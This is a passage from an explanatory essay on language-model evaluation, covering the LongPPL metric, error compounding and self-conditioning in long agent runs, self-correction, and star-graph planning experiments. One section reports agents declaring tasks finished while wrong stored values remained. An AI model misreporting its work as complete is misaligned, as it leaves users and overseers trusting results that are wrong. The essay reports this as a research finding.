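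The tokens that become almost certain probably matter more for a task like finding the folder name. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, isolated such tokens with LongEval, a benchmark in which a model has to look up a number in a long list. As the list grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, the accuracy of one model, CLEX-7B, fell from 82% to 24%, and its perplexity on the number rose from 1.31 to 2.59. Its perplexity on the rest of the answer, which was mostly stock phrasing, rose only from 2.22 to 2.24.

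### LongPPL

Ordinary documents don't come with the answers marked, so Fang and colleagues used a strong model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, to find the tokens that depend on distant text. For each token x, it computes

gain(x) = ln q(x | all the text so far) − ln q(x | only about the last 4,096 tokens)

A token counts as key if the gain is above 2 and ln q(x | all the text so far) is above −2. This means the distant text must multiply the token's probability by more than 7.4 and bring it above 0.135. If the full log raises the probability of the folder name from 0.05 to 0.9, the name is a key token. A token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.05 isn't, because it is still hard to predict from the full text. In a set of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a gain above 2.

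The model under test then predicts the same documents, and its LongPPL is its perplexity on the key tokens alone:

LongPPL = exp(−average of ln q(x | all the text so far), over key tokens)

Fang and colleagues computed both measures for nine models on 50 of the government reports and compared them with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. A correlation of −1 would mean that the score rises in a perfect straight line as perplexity falls:

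| Benchmark | Correlation with ordinary perplexity | Correlation with LongPPL |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench (questions, summaries and code) | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| LongEval (looking up a number) | 0.31 | −0.86 |
| RULER (artificial tasks) | 0.33 | −0.84 |

Earlier studies had also found ordinary perplexity a poor guide to how well models handle long texts. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024), LLaMA2, which can read only 4,096 tokens, had a perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer texts. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), perplexity predicts performance well on tasks with short texts but much less well when the texts are long.

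The middle column of the table probably makes ordinary perplexity look worse than it is, because the nine models use different tokenizers. The four with the highest perplexities (two Qwen models, Phi-3-small and Yi-6B) have larger vocabularies than the other five, so they split the same text into fewer tokens, which raises their average loss per token. The LongEval result for CLEX-7B avoids this problem because it compares a model with itself.

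LongPPL also depends on how one picks the key tokens. When each model picked its own, nearly all got about the same score. When Fang and colleagues dropped the second condition, the correlation with benchmark scores almost disappeared. Moderate changes to the two thresholds mattered much less. The benchmarks mostly test whether a model can find and use information in a text, so even a correlation of −0.96 doesn't show that LongPPL would predict how well an agent carries out a plan.

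A training experiment provides stronger evidence that the averaging itself matters. Fang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on long books, giving more weight to tokens that distant text made easier to predict. The model reached 46% accuracy on LongEval after 100 steps. A copy trained with equal weights reached only 24% after 200 steps, which took slightly longer than the 100 weighted steps. When the training text was scientific papers, the weighted model scored only slightly higher after 200 steps, at 16% against 14%. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, likewise suspect that equal weighting contributes to models' trouble with long texts.

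### When ordinary perplexity does better

In a study of short mathematical reasoning, LongPPL predicted accuracy after training less well than ordinary perplexity did. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, prepared solutions to school-level word problems in 14 styles, from a bare answer to a long explanation with repeated checks. They measured the perplexity of each set of solutions under Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, then trained a copy of the model on each set and tested its accuracy. Styles with lower perplexity tended to produce more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.82. For LongPPL, the correlation was 0.60 with a short context of 64 tokens and 0.62 with 256.

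This is compatible with Fang and colleagues' result. The solutions averaged between 9 and 879 tokens, so they contained little or no distant text. LongPPL discards most tokens to focus on distant dependencies, which in this case removed most of the useful information. Prasad and colleagues also attribute its weaker performance to the short contexts.

The two studies also use perplexity for different purposes. Fang and colleagues scored nine models on the same documents to find out which was best at long texts. Prasad and colleagues scored one model on 14 sets of solutions to find out which set would be best to train it on. In their study, low perplexity means that the solutions are written in a way that is familiar to the model, and nearly every token provides some evidence of that.

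Even in that study, easy filler could make perplexity misleading. Increasing the number of irrelevant steps inserted into short solutions from two to eight lowered perplexity from 3.43 to 2.86, presumably because the added sentences were easy to predict, but the trained model's accuracy fell from 26% to 12%.

### The argument about the last gains

Defenders of loss can accept the dilution arithmetic and still argue that dilution matters less as models improve. Gwern Branwen made the best-known version of this argument in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. A model first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words go together. These patterns occur everywhere, so learning them lowers the loss a great deal. The remaining patterns are rarer and harder to learn, and they connect pieces of text that are further apart.

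One of his examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" incurs one extra bit of loss over the 73-character sentence, or 0.014 bits per character. His next example is stories in which someone is alive and then, ten sentences later, dead. He estimates that such errors add less than 0.0001 bits per character, which is about 0.0003 nats per token for ordinary web text. He concludes that "the last bits are deepest", because a model can gain them only by reasoning about what the text describes.

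The argument holds as loss approaches its minimum. If one token in 1,000 depends on a distant fact, a model that misses all of those tokens has an excess loss of at least about 0.0045, however well it predicts everything else. To get below that, it must learn to use at least some of those facts. But a model with an excess loss of 0.05 can still improve in many other ways. One of Branwen's own reasons for doubt was that a model might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever learning the harder structure.

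Another objection is that the argument could be true and still not help anyone measuring loss. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a post on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical case in which most of the abilities people want from AI come from the last small reduction in loss before it reaches the entropy of text. That reduction might be so small that developers would need vastly larger test sets to detect it. A chart of average loss would then look flat during the most valuable gains.

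### Loss by position

Branwen's order of learning does appear within a single training run. Scheibner and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and measured its loss at each position in a text throughout training. Near the beginning of a text, where the model has little context, the loss quickly approached its final value. Further in, it improved much more slowly but fell by a larger proportion over the part of training they plotted. They describe the effect as small but significant. The model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so the result covers distances of a few pages at most.

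*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives a possible reason. Words far apart are only weakly correlated, so a model needs more text to learn how they are connected. The paper derives how fast loss falls with more training data from two properties of the text: how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows, and how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. The predictions agreed well with experiments on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. If the same holds at much larger scales, much of the benefit of additional data comes from learning to use longer context.

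*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) supports a more modest part of Branwen's account. The loss on an individual token tends to drop during a fairly short period of training, and the smooth average curve reflects how many tokens are at that stage at any one time. This explains how a steady decline can contain many separate advances, but it doesn't establish that the late advances depend on distant text.

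Comparing finished models is less favourable to the argument. One might check whether loss at late positions falls in step with the average, but for long documents it almost has to. In a document of 131,000 tokens, more than 98% of the tokens have at least 2,000 others before them, so the loss at late positions practically is the average. A more informative comparison scores the same late tokens twice, with and without the distant text. Here are three imaginary models:

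| | Loss with only the last 1,000 tokens | Loss with the whole text | Gain from distant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| New model that improved on nearby text | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| New model that improved on distant text | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Both new models have the same loss at late positions, but only one is better at finding the folder name.

Lufkin and colleagues' measurements suggest that larger models mostly resemble the middle row. Model size moved the whole curve of loss against context length up or down without changing its shape, so the larger models were also better when they saw only a little text. If Branwen's last gains had begun to dominate, the distant text should have contributed a growing share of the benefit from context. The exponent η hints at the opposite, since a higher value means that the benefit fades faster with distance:

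| Text | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 9B | Qwen 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Scientific documents | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The value is higher for the larger model in all four comparisons, although some of the differences are tiny. Scheibner and colleagues also found that three of their four models had almost the same loss with more than 1,000 characters of context, but that the models differed considerably with fewer than 100.

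These comparisons use prose and open models with at most 70 billion parameters, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. The recent fall in OpenAI's loss on code could still have come largely from better use of distant files. OpenAI could test this by measuring the loss on the same tokens twice, once with the whole codebase in context and once with only the last 1,000 tokens. If the gap between the two losses had widened as the overall loss fell, that would be much better evidence of growing coherence than the fall itself.

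An agent could still succeed despite a small gap, because it can search its log for the folder name and bring the line back into its recent context. But it first has to recognise that the log contains something worth searching for.

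## What models do when they continue from their own mistakes

An agent that searches its log will also find its own mistakes. Errors compound only if one mistake makes the next more likely. Researchers test this by giving a model two versions of the same history, one correct and one with errors, and comparing how it continues. The first experiments, on models that are tiny by today's standards, seemed to contradict each other.

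### Drift and recovery in early models

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, measured how uncertain a model was about each next token while it wrote. If a model predicted human text perfectly, its own text would look just like human text, and its average uncertainty would equal its loss on human text. In all four models they tested, the uncertainty was higher, and it rose as the text grew longer. Expressed as perplexities:

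| Model | Trained on | Human text | Its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | newspaper articles | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| Larger LSTM | news sentences | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | news sentences | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | web pages | 23.7 | 61.2 |

GPT-2 had the lowest perplexity on human text and the largest rise, but the models worked on different texts, so the table can't show that better predictors drift more. GPT-2's gap is 0.95 nats per token. Braverman and colleagues proved that removing such a gap in the right way also lowers the loss, though perhaps only slightly. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, their formula guarantees a fall of only 0.004 nats per token. So the theory allows a large drift that hardly affects the loss.

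He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia and had it write 20 words after a passage of 20 to 60 words, taken from a real article or written by the model itself. If errors accumulate, the continuation should be worse after the model's own passage, and the gap should widen as the passage gets longer. Automatic scores differed by about 1% at most. After the longest passages, human raters rated the continuations' quality 3.61 out of 5 when the passage was real and 3.59 when the model had written it. Neither gap clearly widened with length.

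Shuffling the words of a real passage before the model continued it lowered the scores by 6% to 9%, but the effect faded as the model kept writing. Tianxing He and colleagues acknowledged that a model that ignores everything before the current word would easily pass their test.

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) added up prediction errors over longer texts. They finetuned a copy of GPT-2 on Wikipedia to stand in for the true distribution, then measured the gap between the original's predictions and the copy's at each token, once on real articles and once on GPT-2's own continuations, up to 512 tokens. If errors did not accumulate, the two totals would be equal. The total on GPT-2's own text was 39% higher with ordinary sampling and 61% higher when the model always chose its most probable token, which often made it repeat itself.

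They describe the growth as near-quadratic. The percentage rose roughly in proportion to length, but a total of 1.4 times the minimum is far below the theoretical worst case of 512 times. They also found that perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with the error on real text but only at 0.40 with the error on GPT-2's own text. Both correlations compare different lengths of text from a single model, so they don't show how well perplexity ranks different models.

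All three results can hold at once. If the excess is 39% after about 500 tokens and grows in proportion to length, it is only about 5% after 60 tokens, the length He and colleagues studied, and their measures would have had trouble detecting a trend that small. They also asked whether the next 20 words were good, and text can be good in every sentence while it wanders from one subject to another. The early models recovered their fluency quickly but didn't get back to the subject. For example, one of GPT-2's continuations in Arora and colleagues' study starts with a naval blockade in the American Civil War and soon reports the death of Jefferson in 1816.

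### Whether larger models drift less

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) repeated the uncertainty measurement on four families of base models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Their loss on the human-written continuations stayed level or fell slightly towards the end, while their uncertainty about their own text kept rising.

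Larger models predict human text better, but they drifted only slightly less on prose than smaller models did. If drift followed loss, the reduction would have been much larger. In the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, a tenfold increase in size reduced drift by about 26% on prose and 55% on programs. In the older families, the reduction on prose was close to zero.

The proposed explanation is that a model sometimes writes something it saw only once in training and doesn't know how to go on from there. More training data makes familiar things more familiar but also brings in new rarities. How fast the chance of hitting a rarity falls depends on how common rare items are. If the nth most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/n^α, then with m training tokens

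chance of writing a token seen only once ∝ m^(1/α − 1)

Cao and colleagues measured α at about 1.1 for the stories and 1.5 for the programs. At those values, ten times as much data cuts the chance by about a fifth for stories and by more than half for programs. Three datasets aren't enough to establish the formula, but it fits the measured drift well. OpenAI's published losses are for code, so they may be a better guide to stability than losses on prose.

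Developers can also stop the drift by forbidding unlikely tokens during sampling or by finetuning the model on instructions and answers. Cao and colleagues found that both methods reduce the uncertainty, even though they raise the model's loss on human text.

### A task with nothing to plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured mistakes rather than uncertainty, using a task in which every step has one right answer. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, it receives a word, looks up its number, adds that to a running total and reports the result. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −40, the right answers to "apple" and then "river" are 12 and −28. Because the model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), any mistake is an error in execution.

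They first solved LeCun's formula for length, keeping its assumptions about errors. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps H that a model completes without a mistake at a success rate of s is

H = ln s / ln p

With a per-step accuracy p of 0.99 and a success rate s of 0.5, the task length H is 0.693/0.01005, or 69 steps. With p at 0.995, it is 138. Single-step accuracy rises by only half a percentage point, but the model can handle tasks twice as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress on long tasks can be fast even when progress on loss or short tests is slowing down.

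Among the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones got much further. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. But the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. If its accuracy were constant, that would require an error rate of about 4.5% per turn. Its error rate on the first turn was far lower, so its accuracy fell as the runs went on.

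Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. One wrong total therefore didn't automatically make the later turns count as wrong.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues wrote the model's earlier answers for it, with a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. That harm shrank as models got larger and almost vanished in those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less susceptible to it, and by some comparisons more so.

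### Why a good predictor repeats errors

Self-conditioning may be a consequence of predicting well. Suppose an archive of accounts was written by many clerks, one to a page. Ninety-nine in 100 get 1% of their sums wrong, and the hundredth gets 30% wrong. At the top of a page, an ideal predictor gives the first sum a 1.3% chance of being wrong. If three of the first ten sums turn out to be wrong, the predictor assigns a 96% probability to the careless clerk having written the page, and gives the next sum a 29% chance of being wrong.

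This predictor has no excess loss. If it writes the accounts itself by sampling from its probabilities, a few unlucky slips will make it write like the careless clerk, much as Andreas's argument about authors implies. Sinha and colleagues make the related point that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern their context contains. Lower loss makes the first slip rarer, but it gives no reason to expect the model to react less to it.

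Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering behaved differently. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Asking other models to reason step by step didn't have this effect, so the extra writing alone doesn't explain it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. They also suggest that the software may help the model think about each turn afresh by removing the reasoning from earlier turns.

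In their reasoning, the models never referred to their earlier answers. Presumably they worked out the total again from the words and the dictionary, which would avoid the earlier errors without correcting them. Hiding all but the latest turns from an ordinary model also helped, which fits this explanation. Telling models to check the previous total helped much less. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks used up the context sooner, and the Qwen3 models often made new arithmetic errors while checking.

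Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could add up only a few numbers, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, could add up more than 100. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy.

### Wrong turns in conversation

A model can't always recompute from the start, because some of the information may not have arrived yet. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 tasks, such as writing a function or solving a word problem, and had a simulated user reveal the instructions a piece at a time. The user might ask how long it will take to make enough snowballs for a fight, and mention only later how many are needed and how fast they melt. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model got the full instructions at once. When the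 model got the same pieces in a single message, performance was only about 5% lower.

Most of the drop in performance was in reliability. Laban and Hayashi ran each task ten times. The score in a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then build on that answer when the missing details arrived.

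In one attempted remedy, the simulated user repeated all the instructions in one message at the end of the conversation. This raised GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks from 59 to 77. GPT-4o scored 91 when it got the same instructions with no conversation before them, so having the earlier exchange in the context lowered its score by 14 points. Much of that exchange consists of the model's own premature answers.

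The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the other models. Their replies were a third longer, and longer replies contained more assumptions, which the model could later confuse with what the user had said. The immunity that Sinha and colleagues found may therefore be limited to tasks in which the model can safely ignore what it said before.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the diagnosis. They attribute the drop to a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants, and report that a method aimed at this misunderstanding greatly reduces the drop. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, write that even frontier models have the problem, but they nearly eliminated it in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their method uses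 one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees all the instructions at once, while the student sees them spread over a conversation, and training moves the student's answers towards the teacher's. After training, the student reached 92% to 100% of its single-message performance. Because no stronger model was involved, the student must already have had the necessary ability.

### Errors a model would correct in someone else's text

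Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated knowing how to fix an error from actually fixing it. He put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, for example the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, and let the model continue. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% when it is the model's own, then its blind spot is

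1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%

Across 14 models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. In reasoning models, it was close to zero and sometimes negative.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. With thinking switched off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer after only 4.5% of its own errors. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79%, and switching thinking on raised it to 89%. The models could evidently correct their errors but rarely started to. Tsui suspects that "Wait" works because such words already accompany second thoughts in pretraining text.

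Tsui traces the missing habit to the demonstrations used in finetuning, because people prefer polished answers. In each of five common collections of demonstrations, at least half of the examples contained no correction word such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example had 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Tsui finetuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The tests were mathematical, but nearly all of those examples were about other subjects, so the model had picked up a general habit.

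The 64.5% figure applies to errors that Tsui planted, which are often obvious. When models were shown, in a user's message, errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected, they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For the rest, the models may not have known the right answer, or may have failed to look for it.

### Later tests

Several experiments from 2026 limit these findings. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) looked only at stretches of a run in which the model had not yet made any error. The failure rate still rose after step 200, from about 0.1% per step to more than 1%. Self-conditioning therefore can't be the only reason accuracy falls, although this result is based on ten late errors.

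*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) ran nine models through 36-turn exchanges, with either their own earlier replies or the correct ones in the history. With short prompts, the two histories led to almost the same results. With one overloaded prompt, the models' replies got steadily worse within ten turns and never recovered, unless the history contained the correct replies. Once a model had answered with a bare acknowledgment, it tended to do so again. So whether errors lead to more errors can depend on how the task is set up, which may be another reason the early studies disagreed.

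Code models also tend to repeat their failed attempts. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) had small code models retry problems they had failed. When the models saw their failed program, 33% to 68% of their new attempts were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when they started from scratch. They also solved more problems when they started from scratch. This advantage shrank as the models grew, because a larger model's failed program was closer to a working one.

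Reasoning doesn't always correct errors either. *FoE* (2026) traced errors in such models' reasoning and found that a wrong value, once written, often reappeared in later steps. Some apparent corrections changed the wording but kept the wrong value.

An agent's mistakes also leave traces outside the text. In Sinha and colleagues' task, replacing the wrong answers in the history removes them completely. If an agent has stored a wrong value in a database, cleaning up its log doesn't change the database. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, collected 319 half-finished planning tasks in which an agent had stored a wrong value. They then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over, with one of four histories, and counted how many of the next two or three unfinished or wrong entries ended up right:

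| What the history contains | Entries right |
|---|---|
| The error, as it happened | 50% |
| A false record that the agent stored the right value | 44% |
| The error and a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The error and a note that identifies it and gives the right value | 66% |

The agents did worse with the false record than with the plain error, even though the false record includes the right value, possibly because they took that entry to be finished. In a second experiment, on everyday apps, agents completed 45% of tasks after a true message that an action had failed, but 28% after a false message that it had succeeded.

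This also happens without any tampering. Of the 1,074 runs that the original agents declared finished, 393 still had a wrong value in the plan that the software had confirmed as stored. The confirmation was accurate because the software had stored what the agent asked for, so the agent would have had to recheck its own choice to find the error.

### What prediction contributes to recovery

Agents now repair many of their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 records of agents using computers and websites. The agents repaired 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. On largely the same desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 588 errors and repaired 46%, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 343 and repaired 66%. Agents that had repaired one error also tended to do better with later errors of the same kind. Repairs in a log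 may therefore make further repairs more likely, just as many errors in a log make further errors more likely, but the same pattern would appear if some tasks were easier than others.

Duan and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how much of this is due to lower loss, because the two Claude models probably differ in both pretraining and later training. Better models also don't necessarily fix a larger share of their mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes a test of unaided self-correction in which GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its mistakes and a much stronger model fixed 16.7%. The stronger model's mistakes were probably harder to spot. It also made far fewer, 6% against 34%, so it would still have far fewer left uncorrected.

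The controlled experiments give a partial answer. A model trained only on prediction returns to fluent text after a disturbance, and larger models stay accurate over longer histories if those histories are correct. Prediction also seems to supply much of the knowledge needed for a repair, since adding one word is often enough to bring it out. But the tendency to continue a flawed history with more flaws did not decrease with model size. Models trained with reinforcement learning resisted this tendency, but mainly where they could ignore their earlier answers.

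Reinforcement learning isn't the only way to teach a model to correct its own errors. Tsui's Llama model acquired much of this habit through ordinary next-token training on text that reasoning models had written. Prediction therefore seems able to teach a model to repair errors if the training text shows errors and repairs. But a company's finished code contains few of either, so two base models could have the same loss on it even if only one had learned to go back and fix an earlier line.

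## Whether next-token training can teach planning

Finished work also leaves out most of the planning behind it. Suppose an engineer has to move three tables to a new database. Orders refer to customers, customers refer to regions, and the new database rejects any record that refers to a record it doesn't yet contain. She works out the sequence in her head, and her log begins with the command to convert regions. To predict that command, a model has to follow the references from orders to customers to regions before any of the sequence appears in the log.

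A good next-token predictor may still make compounding errors when it continues from its own output. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that teacher forcing may cause a separate problem by preventing a model from becoming a good predictor in the first place. Software that checks a model's steps and backs up can help if the model has learned to plan but slips while carrying out the plan, but it has no plan to recover if the model never learned how to choose the first step.

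In theory, a perfect next-token predictor plans, because the right probability for the first token depends on every way the text could continue. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Blondel and colleagues that next-token training is equivalent, in principle, to modelling whole sequences. But training may not find such a predictor.

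### The star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan's test uses a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by links. A start node sits in the middle, and several arms of equal length lead away from it. The model gets all the links in random order, the start node and a goal, which is the end of one arm. It has to write the path from start to goal. With two arms of four nodes each, the links might be

20→94, 7→12, 3→88, 61→20, 45→3, 94→5, 7→61, 12→45

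with 7 as the start and 88 as the goal. The answer is 7, 12, 45, 3, 88. The easy way to find it is to begin at the goal. Only one link leads to 88, and it comes from 3. Only one leads to 3, and it comes from 45, and so on back to the start.

Under teacher forcing, the model sees the true path up to each node it has to predict:

| Path so far | Next node | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
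| 7 | 12 | Trace the path back from 88 |
| 7, 12 | 45 | Find the link that starts at 12 |
| 7, 12, 45 | 3 | Find the link that starts at 45 |
| 7, 12, 45, 3 | 88 | Find the link that starts at 3 |

Only the first step requires a decision. For the rest, the model can copy the next node from the list of links without using the goal. It learns this shortcut quickly, and the loss on those nodes then falls to almost zero, so they provide almost no further training signal.

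That leaves the first step, which is hard to learn by itself. The network has to perform three look-ups in a row internally (88 to 3, 3 to 45, 45 to 12). Getting only two right still gives a wrong answer, so the network gets no credit for partial success. If it could perform any of ten operations at each stage, only one combination in 1,000 would work. With arms of 19 nodes, it would be one in 10¹⁸. This argument, from Bachmann and Nagarajan, is informal and depends on several assumptions. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) later proved in *The Belief State Transformer* that once a model has perfected the shortcut, learning the right path is at least as hard as learning parity (whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones). Parity is known to be hard for networks that learn by small adjustments, because one wrong bit reverses the answer.

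### What the networks learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 graphs of each shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, which had already had ordinary pretraining:

| Graph | Random choice of arm | Ordinary training | Training without the revealed path | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 4 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
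| 2 arms of 19 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms of 4 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms of 4 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms of 4 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

After ordinary training, the network picked an arm at random. A small transformer and Mamba, which isn't a transformer, did no better. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, except on the graph with 20 arms, where even this shortcut was too hard for them to learn. Given the correct first step, the small transformer rarely made a mistake even on paths of length 40, so compounding errors didn't cause its failure to find the goal.

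GPT-2 Large also did no better than chance when it was trained to predict only the first step, so the shortcut doesn't seem to interfere with learning that step. The shortcut is harmful because it stops training on the later nodes from helping the model learn to trace the path.

The average loss can look good even when the model is guessing which arm to take. Suppose it gives each of two arms a probability of one half, then copies the remaining nodes perfectly. Its loss is ln 2, or 0.693, on the first step and zero on the others. Averaged over the path, that is 0.173 for arms of four nodes and 0.036 (a perplexity of 1.04) for arms of 19, yet in both cases the model reaches the goal only half the time. Each graph has only one right answer, so the lowest possible loss is zero, and a developer who knew this could tell something was wrong. With real text, nobody knows the lowest possible loss,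 and the few tokens that matter have little effect on an average taken over many easy ones.

To fix this, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the revealed path with identical placeholder tokens, both in training and in use. The network then has to predict every node from the list of links, with no earlier path nodes to copy from. The easiest node to predict is now 3, which is one link back from the goal, and the next easiest is 45. GPT-2 Large did learn the later nodes sooner than the earlier ones. But when the arms were long or there were 20 of them, it couldn't fit even its training examples. The small transformer succeeded only on the simplest graph, and Mamba failed on all of them.

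Writing the path backwards worked in almost every case, because finding each node then takes a single look-up. However, this requires knowing in advance that backwards is the right order.

### Training models to predict further ahead

*Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) applied a milder version of the idea to real text. At each position, the model predicts the next four tokens at once, without seeing the ones in between. After training, developers can discard the extra predictions and use the model normally.

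"Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction" tentatively explains why training a model to predict the next four tokens at once might help with decisions. The model predicts each token four times, once from each of the four positions before it. If a token is a real decision, the three tokens after it are also hard to predict from any position before it. By the paper's count, the decision therefore influences 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 terms of the loss, compared with four for an inconsequential token.

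Models with 13 billion parameters trained to predict several tokens at once solved 12% more problems on one programming benchmark and 17% more on another than comparable next-token models did. The method made small models worse and did not improve scores on multiple-choice tests. On school mathematics, predicting two tokens helped after 200 billion tokens of training but hurt after 500 billion. The advantage in programming also shrank as a model with 7 billion parameters trained for longer. Several companies, including DeepSeek, have still adopted the method, though *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's version was meant to speed up text generation.

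Four tokens are a few words, far too short for most plans. Hu and colleagues' Belief State Transformer covers whole texts by adding a second network that reads the end of a text backwards. Given a beginning and an ending, the model has to predict both the token after the beginning and the token before the ending. In one such exercise on the graph above, the model is given the links and the ending 45, 3, 88, and has to predict the token before that ending. That token is 12, the first step that ordinary training couldn't teach, and here the model needs only one look-up to find it.

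When generating text, the model gets an empty ending and writes from left to right as usual. It solved all three kinds of graph that Hu and colleagues tried, including the one with 19-node arms. Removing either the backward network or the backward predictions left it guessing. Hu and colleagues' other experiments used children's stories of at most 256 tokens, and they leave open how well the model performs at larger scale.

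They also proved that a model can predict every next token perfectly even if its final internal state lacks some of the information needed to predict the rest of the text. Such a model would still write perfect text, because it could work out the missing information when needed. So neither a low loss nor, in some texts, good writing requires a complete plan in advance.

### Punchlines and summaries

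Ordinary training fails completely on the star graph, which is an extreme case. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for milder harm in tasks that require looking only two tokens ahead. One inspiration for these tasks is the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer must have it in mind when choosing "shoes" and "spies".

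In the artificial version, the model writes two siblings and then their parent. If it chooses the parent before writing the siblings, it only needs to learn which children each parent has, which is 5,000 facts for 100 parents with 50 children each. Under teacher forcing, the parent is easy to predict from the two siblings, so training does little to make the model choose it in advance. The model then has to learn directly which children are siblings, which means learning 250,000 pairs.

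Nagarajan and colleagues measured the share of outputs that followed the rule, weren't duplicates and weren't in the training data. For a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, training without the revealed answer raised this share nearly fivefold on two of the four tasks. The next-token version mostly repeated its training examples. On real news summaries, the larger models gained only slightly in variety, and sometimes not noticeably. The researchers think next-token training could learn the tasks with more data, and they expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows.

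In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict both the next token and a summary of everything that comes later. Their simplest summary is an unordered list of the words that will appear. On star graphs with two arms, this gave perfect accuracy, while multi-token prediction failed to solve the longer graphs even with four extra predictions. A list of words works badly when much of the later text is unrelated to the current text, so they also trained a second model to read text backwards and used its internal state as the summary.

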